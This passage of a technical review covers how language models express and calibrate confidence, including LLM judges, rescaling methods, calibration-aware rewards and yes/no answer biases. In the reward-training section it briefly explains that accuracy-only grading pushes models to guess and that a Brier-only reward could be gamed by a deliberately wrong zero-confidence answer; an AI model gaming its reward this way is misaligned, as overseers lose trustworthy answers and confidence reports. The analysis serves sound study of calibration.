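These results conflict less with the table from Wang and colleagues than they first appear to. In both studies, small judges that chose directly between two responses did better with reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues also compared only final verdicts, which left out the information in the non-reasoning judges' probability distributions. Their models had special training in long reasoning, whereas Wang and colleagues asked ordinary models for a short explanation. Reasoning is often worthwhile for someone who will keep only the label, but its drawbacks are greater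 when the probabilities behind a single score matter.

A reasoning chain can also influence the verdict of a judge that did not write it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges check Qwen3-8B's answers to factual questions. Only 23% of the answers were right. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when it saw only the answers and 88% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19% when it saw the reasoning, and its verdicts became more accurate. The stronger judge used the reasoning to find mistakes, while the weaker one was mostly persuaded by it. A judge reading its own reasoning is in a different situation, but these results show that fluent text before a verdict can change it substantially in either direction.

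### Stated confidence after reasoning

The probability of the last token is a poor guide to doubts that arose during reasoning, but the confidence a model states afterwards might reflect them, because the model can use its whole chain of thought. The main evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with ordinary post-trained models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Every model worked through the question, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

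In 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, the Brier score and AUROC). The table shows one pair of models on two sets of factual questions, where reasoning makes little difference to accuracy.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.176 | 0.769 |
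| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.720 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |

On NonambigQA the reasoning model was slightly less accurate but better calibrated, so the improvement in calibration isn't just a result of getting more answers right. Most of that improvement was in the level of confidence, and AUROC rose only a little. On difficult exam questions outside mathematics, the model's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. It also rarely stated a confidence below 55%, even though it got about half of the NonambigQA questions wrong.

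Yoon and colleagues then cut the chains off at different points and asked for an immediate answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved fairly steadily as the chains went on, but the ordinary models' showed no consistent improvement. In one example, the model's answer was "Cleisthenes" at every point. Its confidence rose after the chain included the fact that he had created the council of 500, fell when Pericles came up, and rose again once Pericles was ruled out.

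To see which parts of a chain mattered, they used GPT-4.1 to edit the chains of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and had the model state its confidence again. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Chain before the stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
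| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives did the most damage, leaving an ECE about as bad as with no chain at all. This fits the sum over chains. When the model tries out a second answer and then returns to the first, some of the disagreement that would otherwise exist only between chains appears within one chain, where it can affect the stated confidence. A chain that argues straight for one answer contains no trace of the others. (Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but improved its ranking of answers, another case in which calibration and separation move in opposite directions.)

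Models not trained to reason also became better calibrated when Yoon and colleagues gave them three examples of exploratory reasoning. In the strongest case, the ECE of GLM-4-32B on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Making a reasoning model continue for longer did not reliably help. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that written reasoning did not improve stated confidence, possibly because models of that time usually wrote straightforward explanations with little backtracking.

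Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning made pretrained models underconfident, but they measured agreement among samples. Yoon and colleagues measured the confidence that post-trained models stated after reasoning, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, one study of mid-sized models from 2025 does not establish that reasoning models are well calibrated in general.

The main reason for caution comes from Kumaran, who tested four models that reason before answering (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B) as well as models that don't. Token confidence was available for seven combinations of reasoning model and dataset, and in four of them stated confidence was better than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. In the models without reasoning, token confidence was always better. We would expect this difference if the last token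 no longer carries most of the uncertainty when a model reasons first.

Stated confidence still predicted whether a model would commit to its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. This held in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16, compared with 0.13 for the models without reasoning. Reasoning had apparently not made stated confidence a purer measure of correctness. The test may have contributed, because the models saw their chain again both when they rated their confidence and when they decided whether to commit. A confidently worded chain could have raised both the rating and the willingness to commit, whether or not the answer was right.

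## Can correction or training improve calibration?

Anyone who finds that a model's confidence is too high can correct the numbers afterwards or train the model to produce better ones. Correction needs only a few hundred graded answers and often removes most of the calibration error. Training takes much more work, but it can also improve the separation between right and wrong answers, which correcting a single score cannot do.

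### Rescaling the numbers

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each confidence c by a constant T:

corrected confidence = σ(log-odds(c) / T)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns log-odds back into a probability. As with sampling temperature, a T above 1 moves confidence towards 0.5 and a T below 1 moves it away. But this correction comes after the model has answered, so it doesn't change the answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found this simple method surprisingly effective for the image and text classifiers of the time.

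Platt scaling, an older method, has two constants:

corrected confidence = σ(a × log-odds(c) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a = 1/T and b = 0. With either method, a developer usually picks the constants that give the lowest log loss on the graded answers.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, stating a confidence of 0.95 for half of them and 0.80 for the other half. It gets 60% of the first half right and 40% of the second.

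| Stated confidence | Share right | After temperature scaling (T = 17) | After Platt scaling (a = 0.52, b = −1.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

Platt scaling matches both groups exactly, but temperature scaling can't. It divides the log-odds by a positive number, which doesn't change their sign, so a confidence above 0.5 stays above 0.5.

In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves a general version of this. If every confidence is above 0.5 and the model's accuracy is below 0.5, the ECE after temperature scaling always exceeds 0.5 minus the accuracy. Shen tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was the highest one allowed in the search.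 Gemma 3 1B, which got a quarter of the science questions right, had an ECE of 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for two 3-billion-parameter models. On open questions, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.25 to 0.30, while Platt scaling brought it below 0.04. On multiple-choice questions, where the original error was much smaller, both methods brought it below 0.03.

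### What rescaling cannot change

Both corrections are strictly increasing (provided that a is positive), so they change neither the ranking nor AUROC. Someone who accepts only answers above a cut-off can still select the same sets of answers, because every cut-off on the old scale has an equivalent on the new one. Two answers with a confidence of 0.95 also receive the same corrected value, even if one is right and the other wrong.

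Gemma 3 1B had an ECE of 0.030 but an AUROC of 0.516, hardly better than chance. The much more capable Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its AUROC was only 0.509. Shen also looked for cut-offs that would keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 20%, with 95% confidence. Only 3 of the 22 combinations had one, and none did for a limit of 10%, partly because 200 graded questions are too few to prove a low error rate.

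Other corrections can create ties. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function to the graded answers and gives every confidence on the same step the same value. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence values to about five.

A weak signal also becomes nearly constant once it is calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling often cut calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but left the confidence values in a narrow range near the overall accuracy. The paper favors temperature scaling for this reason. But Platt scaling with a positive slope preserves the ranking of answers, as temperature scaling does, and if high-confidence answers are barely more accurate than low-confidence ones, their calibrated values must be close together.

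The limit on ranking applies to corrections of a single score. With three or more labels, temperature scaling uses the whole distribution and can separate cases with the same top probability. The two claims from earlier had distributions of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06, and of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, their top probabilities become 0.52 and 0.63, because the second claim's top label is further ahead of the next one. At T = 2, they become 0.43 and 0.40, so the order reverses.

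### Stated probabilities have no logits

Temperature scaling was designed for the raw scores inside a network, which are missing when a model writes its probabilities as text. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that putting the stated probabilities into the softmax instead distorts them. They are already in the form a softmax produces, and applying another softmax flattens them. With two labels, even a stated probability of 1 becomes e/(1 + e), or about 0.73. On a set of film reviews, this step made an overconfident model look underconfident, and the fitted temperature was 0.31, which sharpens the distribution instead of softening it.

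Their solution is to use the logarithm of each stated probability as a substitute score. The true scores may differ from these by a constant, but the softmax cancels any constant added to all of them. The correction then simplifies to

corrected pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Temperature scaling with T = 2 changes a stated confidence of 0.95 to 0.81 and one of 0.05 to 0.19. It leaves 0 and 1 unchanged at any temperature, so a developer has to move those values slightly towards 0.5 first.

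The 2024 study tested Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral on film reviews, six emotions and 60 types of request to a voice assistant. With greedy decoding, ECE fell in all nine combinations of model and task, for example from 0.169 to 0.049 for Mixtral on the emotions. The fitted temperatures ranged from 0.64 to 1.75, so some of the stated distributions were too cautious. For Claude 3 Sonnet on the emotions, however, log loss rose even though ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.039.

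*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) applied the same method to a model trained with rewards for correct answers, which needed a much larger correction than in earlier work. On medical exam questions, the best temperature was about 48, which compressed stated confidences of 0.5 to 1 into the range 0.50 to 0.62. As expected, this did not change the ranking of answers by confidence, so it did not help choose which answers to withhold.

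### A correction may not suit another task

The small models in Shen's study typically stated a confidence between 0.80 and 1, whether the questions were easy or hard. The right correction therefore depended on how many answers were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. For Gemma 3 4B, they were 3.24 and 57.8. Using the science temperature on the misconception questions would have left both models badly overconfident.

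Some corrections make forecasts more confident. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) averages several model forecasts of an event and multiplies the log-odds by √3, which turns 0.80 into 0.92. This improved its Brier score because the averages had been too cautious. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried the same multiplier on other forecasts, and the Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. A correction that helps one system can therefore harm another, though the change here was small.

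A compromise is to share some of the correction between tasks. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits one slope and one intercept for all its questions, plus an offset for each of nine sources, with a penalty that keeps the offsets small. This still requires past questions with known outcomes from each source.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Correction doesn't change how a model behaves, and some of that behavior may come from the way developers grade models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right should guess, because a guess earns 0.1 points on average and a blank earns none. The same holds for any chance above zero, so admitting ignorance is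 never the best strategy.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Declining to answer would have been more useful, but on a test that counts only right answers, a model that declines can never score higher than one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

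They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the earlier rule for when answering pays, worked backwards from the threshold to the penalty, so a model gains by answering only when its chance of being right is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, so a 70% chance of being right isn't enough. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as two points, but its own formula gives three.)

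The argument proves what a model should do to maximise its score, but it doesn't show that benchmarks cause most of the guessing. Stating the penalty in the prompt may have little effect by itself, since models in the study of penalties described earlier abstained about equally often whatever the penalty for a mistake. They would probably have to learn during training from scores that include the penalty.

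### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the confidence that the model states has no effect on it, so nothing discourages the model from always stating 100%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) add a penalty based on the Brier score. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

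R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The expected penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Subtracting this from p, the expected reward for correctness, gives

expected R = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model scores 0.36 on average by stating 0.6 and 0.20 by stating 1. A model that states p scores p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so accuracy and calibration don't conflict.

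Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Log loss also gives the model the best expected score for a given answer when it reports its true confidence, but the penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for correctness. Under log loss, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being correct would score an average of 0.6 − 0.673, or −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

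Damani and colleagues trained the base Qwen2.5-7B model on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Model | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
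| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward improved both calibration and separation with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the written discussion of uncertainty that the model produced before stating its confidence. When the model skipped this discussion, its ECE on the familiar questions rose only to 0.09, whereas the correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.34 when asked to include one.

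Results were weaker in mathematics, where the model trained with the combined reward had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for a separate confidence model, and both had an ECE of 0.10. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was still high at 0.21, and it often assigned contradictory answers confidences that summed to more than 1. Later methods, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), build on the same reward and also use confidence stated during the reasoning.

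### Confidence values the model never tries

Training may not reach the optimum in the derivation. Wang and colleagues' training lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE but didn't improve its AUROC, which they traced to the confidence the model stated before training. In Qwen3-8B and two other models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

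Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries. If it states value i with probability πᵢ, the push that training gives to that value's raw score is

πᵢ × (expected reward for value i − average expected reward)

Suppose a model is right on 30% of a certain kind of problem and can state a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.3. Stating 0.3, which matches its accuracy, earns an expected Brier reward 0.36 higher than stating 0.9. If the model states each value half the time, the push towards 0.3 is 0.09. If it states 0.3 only once in a thousand responses, the push is 250 times smaller, and that value may hardly ever appear during training.

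Their method, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with a wide range of values before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 responses to each training question and gives each response a target confidence:

target = ½ × (share of the 50 that are right) + ½ × (1 if this response is right, otherwise 0)

If 20 of the 50 responses are right, each right one gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one gets 0.2. The average target is still 0.4, the model's success rate on that question, but matching the individual targets also requires the model to detect signs that a particular response is wrong.

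Since 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, Wang and colleagues drew equal numbers of responses for each target value. They trained the model to state the target confidence after every response, but to imitate the reasoning and answers of only the correct ones, so that it could learn to express low confidence in wrong answers without learning to produce them.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, then tested it on eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general questions. The reward in the table comes from Damani and colleagues.

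| Training | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | General questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reward only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

On unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone made the model less overconfident but worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The combination did best on every measure in the table, and starting with CalibSFT also improved ECE and AUROC for the four other reward methods tested. Average accuracy rose slightly. But ECE was about twice as high on general questions as on mathematics, which means much of what the model learned about its own reliability was specific to the subject.

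### Teaching a model its own success rate

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows that training can easily remove the most important examples. The study tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in one response, a confidence that reflected how often it was right across ten sampled answers. It sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The study pre-registered its method and its rule for judging success, putting both on public record before the experiment.

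The plan was to train only on questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so that it wouldn't learn wrong answers. This left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets. The model could meet these targets by always stating 95%, and it learned to do roughly that. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. These results met the pre-registered criterion for stopping.

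A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, higher than the 0.701 for a measure based on the entropy of the first token. A control model with the same targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to the right question.

The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups rather than to state graded probabilities. It gave 498 answers a confidence of 95%, and 77% of them were right. It gave another 494 a confidence of 5%, and 22% of those were right. Platt scaling could correct those two confidence values but not rank the answers within either group. Accuracy stayed low, at 49.7%.

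The paper reports that the model recovered about three-quarters of the separation available from ten samples, which had an AUROC of 0.999. But that AUROC came from counting how many samples were right, which requires the answer key. A user who could see only how far the ten samples agreed would have had a weaker signal.

On MMLU exam questions, which were not in the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The apparent rise in accuracy from 54% to 77% is unreliable because the answer format also changed and the control model gave only 66 readable answers out of 498. All the evidence for the improvement comes from one training run of one small model, so the experiment needs repeating.

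Learning one way to express confidence doesn't necessarily help with another. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), models trained to state their confidence in single answers did not get better at choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not improve their stated confidence in single answers. Training on both tasks together brought broader gains.

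### Keeping human disagreement

All the training described so far assumes that each answer is right or wrong. When annotators disagree about a label, training on the majority's choice teaches the model to be certain about cases that divided them. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, train on the full distribution of votes instead.

Suppose three people label a blurry photograph "cat" and two label it "dog". Under the log loss, the best P(cat) is 1 with the majority label as the target and 0.6 with the votes. (Despite the paper's title, most of this uncertainty is aleatoric in the sense used earlier, because it lies in the photograph.)

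Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on three datasets. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how far the predictions were from the votes. They also checked whether the predictions were more spread out where people disagreed more.

| Dataset | Divergence from votes (majority / full votes) | Correlation with human disagreement (majority / full votes) | Accuracy against the majority (majority / full votes) |
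|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.367 / 0.319 | 0.13 / 0.28 | 51.8% / 55.3% |
| Politeness | 0.430 / 0.361 | 0.23 / 0.29 | 52.0% / 52.0% |
| Ambiguous photographs | 0.596 / 0.406 | 0.35 / 0.49 | 78.5% / 78.1% |

Training on the votes brought the predictions closer to human judgments on all three datasets without a significant loss of accuracy. The paper gives an average reduction in divergence of 32%, but that figure is for the photographs; the average over the three datasets is about 20%. The correlations remain modest, so the models often failed to predict which cases people would disagree about.

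Correction after training has the same problem if it relies on majority labels. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) fitted one temperature to majority labels and another to all the human votes, for image classifiers and small language models. The temperature fitted to the votes was always higher, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.5, so calibrating to the majority left the models overconfident. On one dataset, fitting to the votes lowered the Brier score of the language model BERT-base against the human distribution from 0.206 to 0.156.

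Neither study tested a modern assistant. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on fixed numerical representations of the texts and images, and Dogah's largest language model had 340 million parameters. It remains to be tested whether a large generative model would keep the distribution of votes after such training and apply it to new kinds of questions.

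## How can a real difference in probability be told from an artefact?

In the loan example, the older applicant's "yes" had lower log-odds than the younger one's. This gap might come from the words "yes" and "no", the order in which the prompt lists them, or the format of the answer, rather than from age.

A general preference for one answer word can't produce the gap by itself, because it shifts both applicants' log-odds equally. The form of the question creates a false gap only when it affects the two applicants differently. That can happen when both appear in one prompt and one has to come first, or when their files state the same facts in different words.

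### The verdict, the word and the position

When a model answers "yes", it gives a verdict, but it also chooses a particular word and one of two options listed in a particular order. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these three by putting 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, in 23 settings that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned. In each dilemma, one course of action causes harm or breaks a rule for a greater good, and the other follows the rule.

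The models first rated how acceptable each course of action was, on scales that differed in length, direction and wording. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance from −1 to 1. Equivalent forms of the rating question gave fairly similar results, with a typical spread of 0.14.

The yes-or-no answers were much less stable. Huang asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" about the same course. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports the course when "yes" expresses support, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

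stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

A model that outputs "yes" to each question 40% of the time has a p₊ of 0.4 and a p₋ of 0.6. Its stance is 0, and its pull is −0.2, towards "no".

Printing "no" before "yes" separates the word from the position. A preference for the word "no" stays the same when the order changes, whereas a preference for the last option changes direction:

word = ½ × (pull with "yes" first + pull with "no" first)

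position = ½ × (pull with "yes" first − pull with "no" first)

One objection is that a model might neither approve nor oppose, and so answer "no" to both questions without contradicting itself. Huang used arbitrary labels, which help to test this, telling the models to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, then swapping the letters and the order. A model that rejects both statements should keep choosing whichever letter means "no", but there is no reason to expect this from a model that only favours the word "no". The last column below gives the preference for the affirmative verdict that remains after averaging over letters and orders.

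| Model, without reasoning | Pull with "yes" first | Part due to the word | Part due to the position | Preference for agreeing, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

When "yes" came first, Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything, and its probabilities of "yes" to the two questions added up to about 0.09 instead of 1. This preference disappeared when the options were labelled with letters, so it came mainly from the word and its place in the prompt. Both Claude rows are based on incomplete sets of usable answers. All the sizeable position effects in Claude models favoured the last option, while both Gemini models favoured the first. The direction could reverse in the same model with different labels, so it is not a fixed trait of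 a model family.

Luna would have passed a test that used only "yes" and "no" as answers, but when the answers were letters, it strongly favoured agreeing, whatever the question. If the two effects add, its bias towards the word "no" must have almost cancelled its bias towards agreeing.

Luna's result also depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite action, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", the preference for agreeing fell from 0.42 to 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. A tester should therefore try more than one way of reversing a question.

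Subtracting a model's average pull from later results is not a safe correction for a single pair of cases. Each pair needs its own test. Huang tested something close to this correction by using Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas to predict its pull on ten new ones. The predicted average for the word was −0.44 and the actual average was −0.49, but the correlation between prediction and result across individual dilemmas was only 0.20.

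### When "yes" has two meanings

Adding "not" is a poor way to reverse a question. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either "yes" or "no". In Japanese, answering a neutral negative question with "hai" (yes) confirms the negative.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, about up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. In one condition, the model had to write a sentence beginning with "yes" or "no". The researchers classified each reply twice, once by applying a fixed rule to its first word and once by having Claude Sonnet 5 classify the whole sentence.

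| Type of question | Replies in which the two readings conflict | Correlation between the two readings across stories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("Was what Finn did wrong?") | 3.3% | 0.99 |
| Negative ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") | 31.3% | 0.67 |

The models' judgments hardly changed. The sentences they wrote after negative questions had a correlation of 0.94 with those they wrote when they didn't have to start with "yes" or "no". But the meaning of the first word varied, even within one language. In English, "yes" followed the fixed rule 99% of the time after "Don't you think…?" but only 22% of the time after questions such as "Do you not agree?"

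The sentence readings come from a model and could be wrong. When stronger judges rechecked the conflicting replies, they agreed with the sentence reading in at least 93% of cases after negative questions, but in only about half after plain ones. The 3.3% in the table is therefore probably too high.

On plain questions, all 48 combinations of model and language favoured "no". About 61% of clear answers were "no"; consistent answers would have given 50%. In a separate test with lettered statements, models chose the second statement about 55% of the time. They also favoured the statement that repeated the question's term, such as "wrong" after a question about whether an act was wrong. Swapping the order of the statements corrects for the preference for the second statement, but correcting for the repeated term requires also asking whether the act was right.

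### A judgment behind the verdict

A gap that disappears when the question changes form may still have been real, because the model may have failed to express its judgment in the new form. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, looked for judgments that persist despite such failures. In their main tests, open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters judged whether proposed answers were correct.

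They took the hidden vector just before the verdict and subtracted its average for wrong answers from its average for right ones. They used the resulting direction, w, to score new answers. The score separated right from wrong answers when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?", but did much worse when the question ended in "incorrect" instead.

To remove the effect of the instruction, they gave the model the same answer under two instructions and subtracted one hidden vector from the other. Since the answer was the same, the difference reflected the instruction. Over many answers, these differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. If the columns of a matrix E are those directions, the corrected direction is

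w′ = w − EEᵀw

Jang and colleagues call the score along w′ the isolated judgment. They tested it on four instructions that they had not used to find E. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Instruction | Model's verdict | Original score | Isolated judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" means correct | 0.788 | 0.815 | 0.818 |
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
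| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| 0 means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

AUROC fell by an average of 0.127 for the verdict and 0.024 for the isolated judgment across the four altered instructions. Removing the same number of random directions did not help, so the improvement depended on removing the directions related to the instruction. Halfway through the network, even the original score was almost the same under the ordinary, negated and "No means correct" instructions, and the differences appeared in later layers.

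In another test, Jang and colleagues trained the score to predict the model's own "yes" or "no" to the ordinary question. They then looked at answers for which the negated question produced the opposite judgment. The isolated score, read under the negated question, still predicted the original judgment with an AUROC of 0.953.

These results are evidence that a model can retain the information needed for a judgment and still give the wrong verdict when the instructions are awkward. They are weaker evidence that the model has a single, settled judgment. A score fitted to the hidden vector from before the model was asked to judge anything already had an AUROC of 0.741, so much of the signal may consist of features that correlate with right answers. The main score was fitted to graded answers, so Yamin and colleagues' objection to probes applies to it too.

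AUROC also measures how well a score ranks many answers, so it can't show whether a gap between two particular cases is genuine. The method requires access to hidden vectors, and Jang and colleagues tested it only on two-way judgments and models of up to 32 billion parameters. For most users, the lesson is to be careful when a gap disappears only when the question is negated.

### Testing one matched pair

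Repeating one prompt can make an estimate more precise, but it isn't enough to tell a real difference from an artefact of the wording, because the wording stays the same. In Huang's rating questions, different forms of the question accounted for about 90% of the variation between answers in a typical setting, and repeated answers to the same form for only about 10%.

Suppose the bank wants to test the two applicants aged 30 and 70. It could proceed as follows:

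1. Write two files that differ only in age, and put each in its own prompt. If both have to share a prompt, swap their positions and average.
2. Record the log-odds of approval in every version. When the question is whether to refuse the loan, this means the log-odds of "no".
3. Swap the order of "yes" and "no".
4. Replace the words with A and B, then swap the meanings and the order of the letters.
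5. Reverse the question by asking whether the bank should refuse, and avoid "not".
6. Repeat all these versions with about ten paraphrases of the question.
7. Send some unchanged prompts again to measure noise, and alternate between the two applicants so that an update to the model can't affect only one.
8. Average the gap over all versions of each paraphrase, then calculate an interval from the differences between paraphrases.

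A control pair is also useful. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight models that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. The models chose the better of two responses, with and without a note about the identity of the assistant behind one of them. Notes that named a group such as refugees changed about 3 in 100 more verdicts than resending the same prompt did. But a note that said "software engineer" changed about 4 in 100, so the effect came from adding a note, whatever it said. The bank could likewise compare two files that differ only in the applicant's birth month.

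The figures below are invented. The first pair is the two applicants of different ages. The second pair comes from different towns, whose local branches keep records differently. The first applicant's branch writes "Has always paid in full and on time", and the second's writes "Missed payments: no. Unpaid debts: no". Each figure is the first applicant's log-odds of approval minus the second's, averaged over orders, letter meanings and ten paraphrases.

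| Question | Labels | Gap, age pair | Gap, town pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the bank approve? | yes / no | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Should the bank refuse? | yes / no | 0.85 | −0.75 |
| Should the bank approve? | A / B | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Should the bank refuse? | A / B | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Average | | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 95% interval | | 0.69 to 1.11 | −0.14 to 0.14 |

If the bank had asked only the first question, the two gaps would have looked much the same. The reversed question separates them. With "yes" and "no" as labels, half the sum of the two gaps estimates the difference in judgment, and half their difference estimates the effect of the answer's form:

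judgment = ½ × (gap for "approve" + gap for "refuse")

form = ½ × (gap for "approve" − gap for "refuse")

The judgment part is 0.90 and the form part 0.05 for the age pair, compared with 0.05 and 0.80 for the town pair. In the town pair, the second applicant's file made "no" more likely whether it meant approval or refusal, and the effect disappeared when letters replaced the words. The bank could confirm this by rewriting both files in the same style, which should remove the gap even in answers to the first question.

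If the town gap had vanished only when the bank asked about refusal, the result would have been harder to interpret, because the models Jang and colleagues tested judged less reliably under reversed instructions. The letters settle the matter here, because there is no gap even when the bank asks about approval. A bank without letters could ask the model for a decision in free text and have a second model classify it. Huang found that decisions obtained this way agreed well with the graded ratings (typical correlation 0.87).

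To calculate the interval, the bank takes the average gap for each of the ten paraphrases and finds their standard deviation, s. With ten values, the 95% interval is

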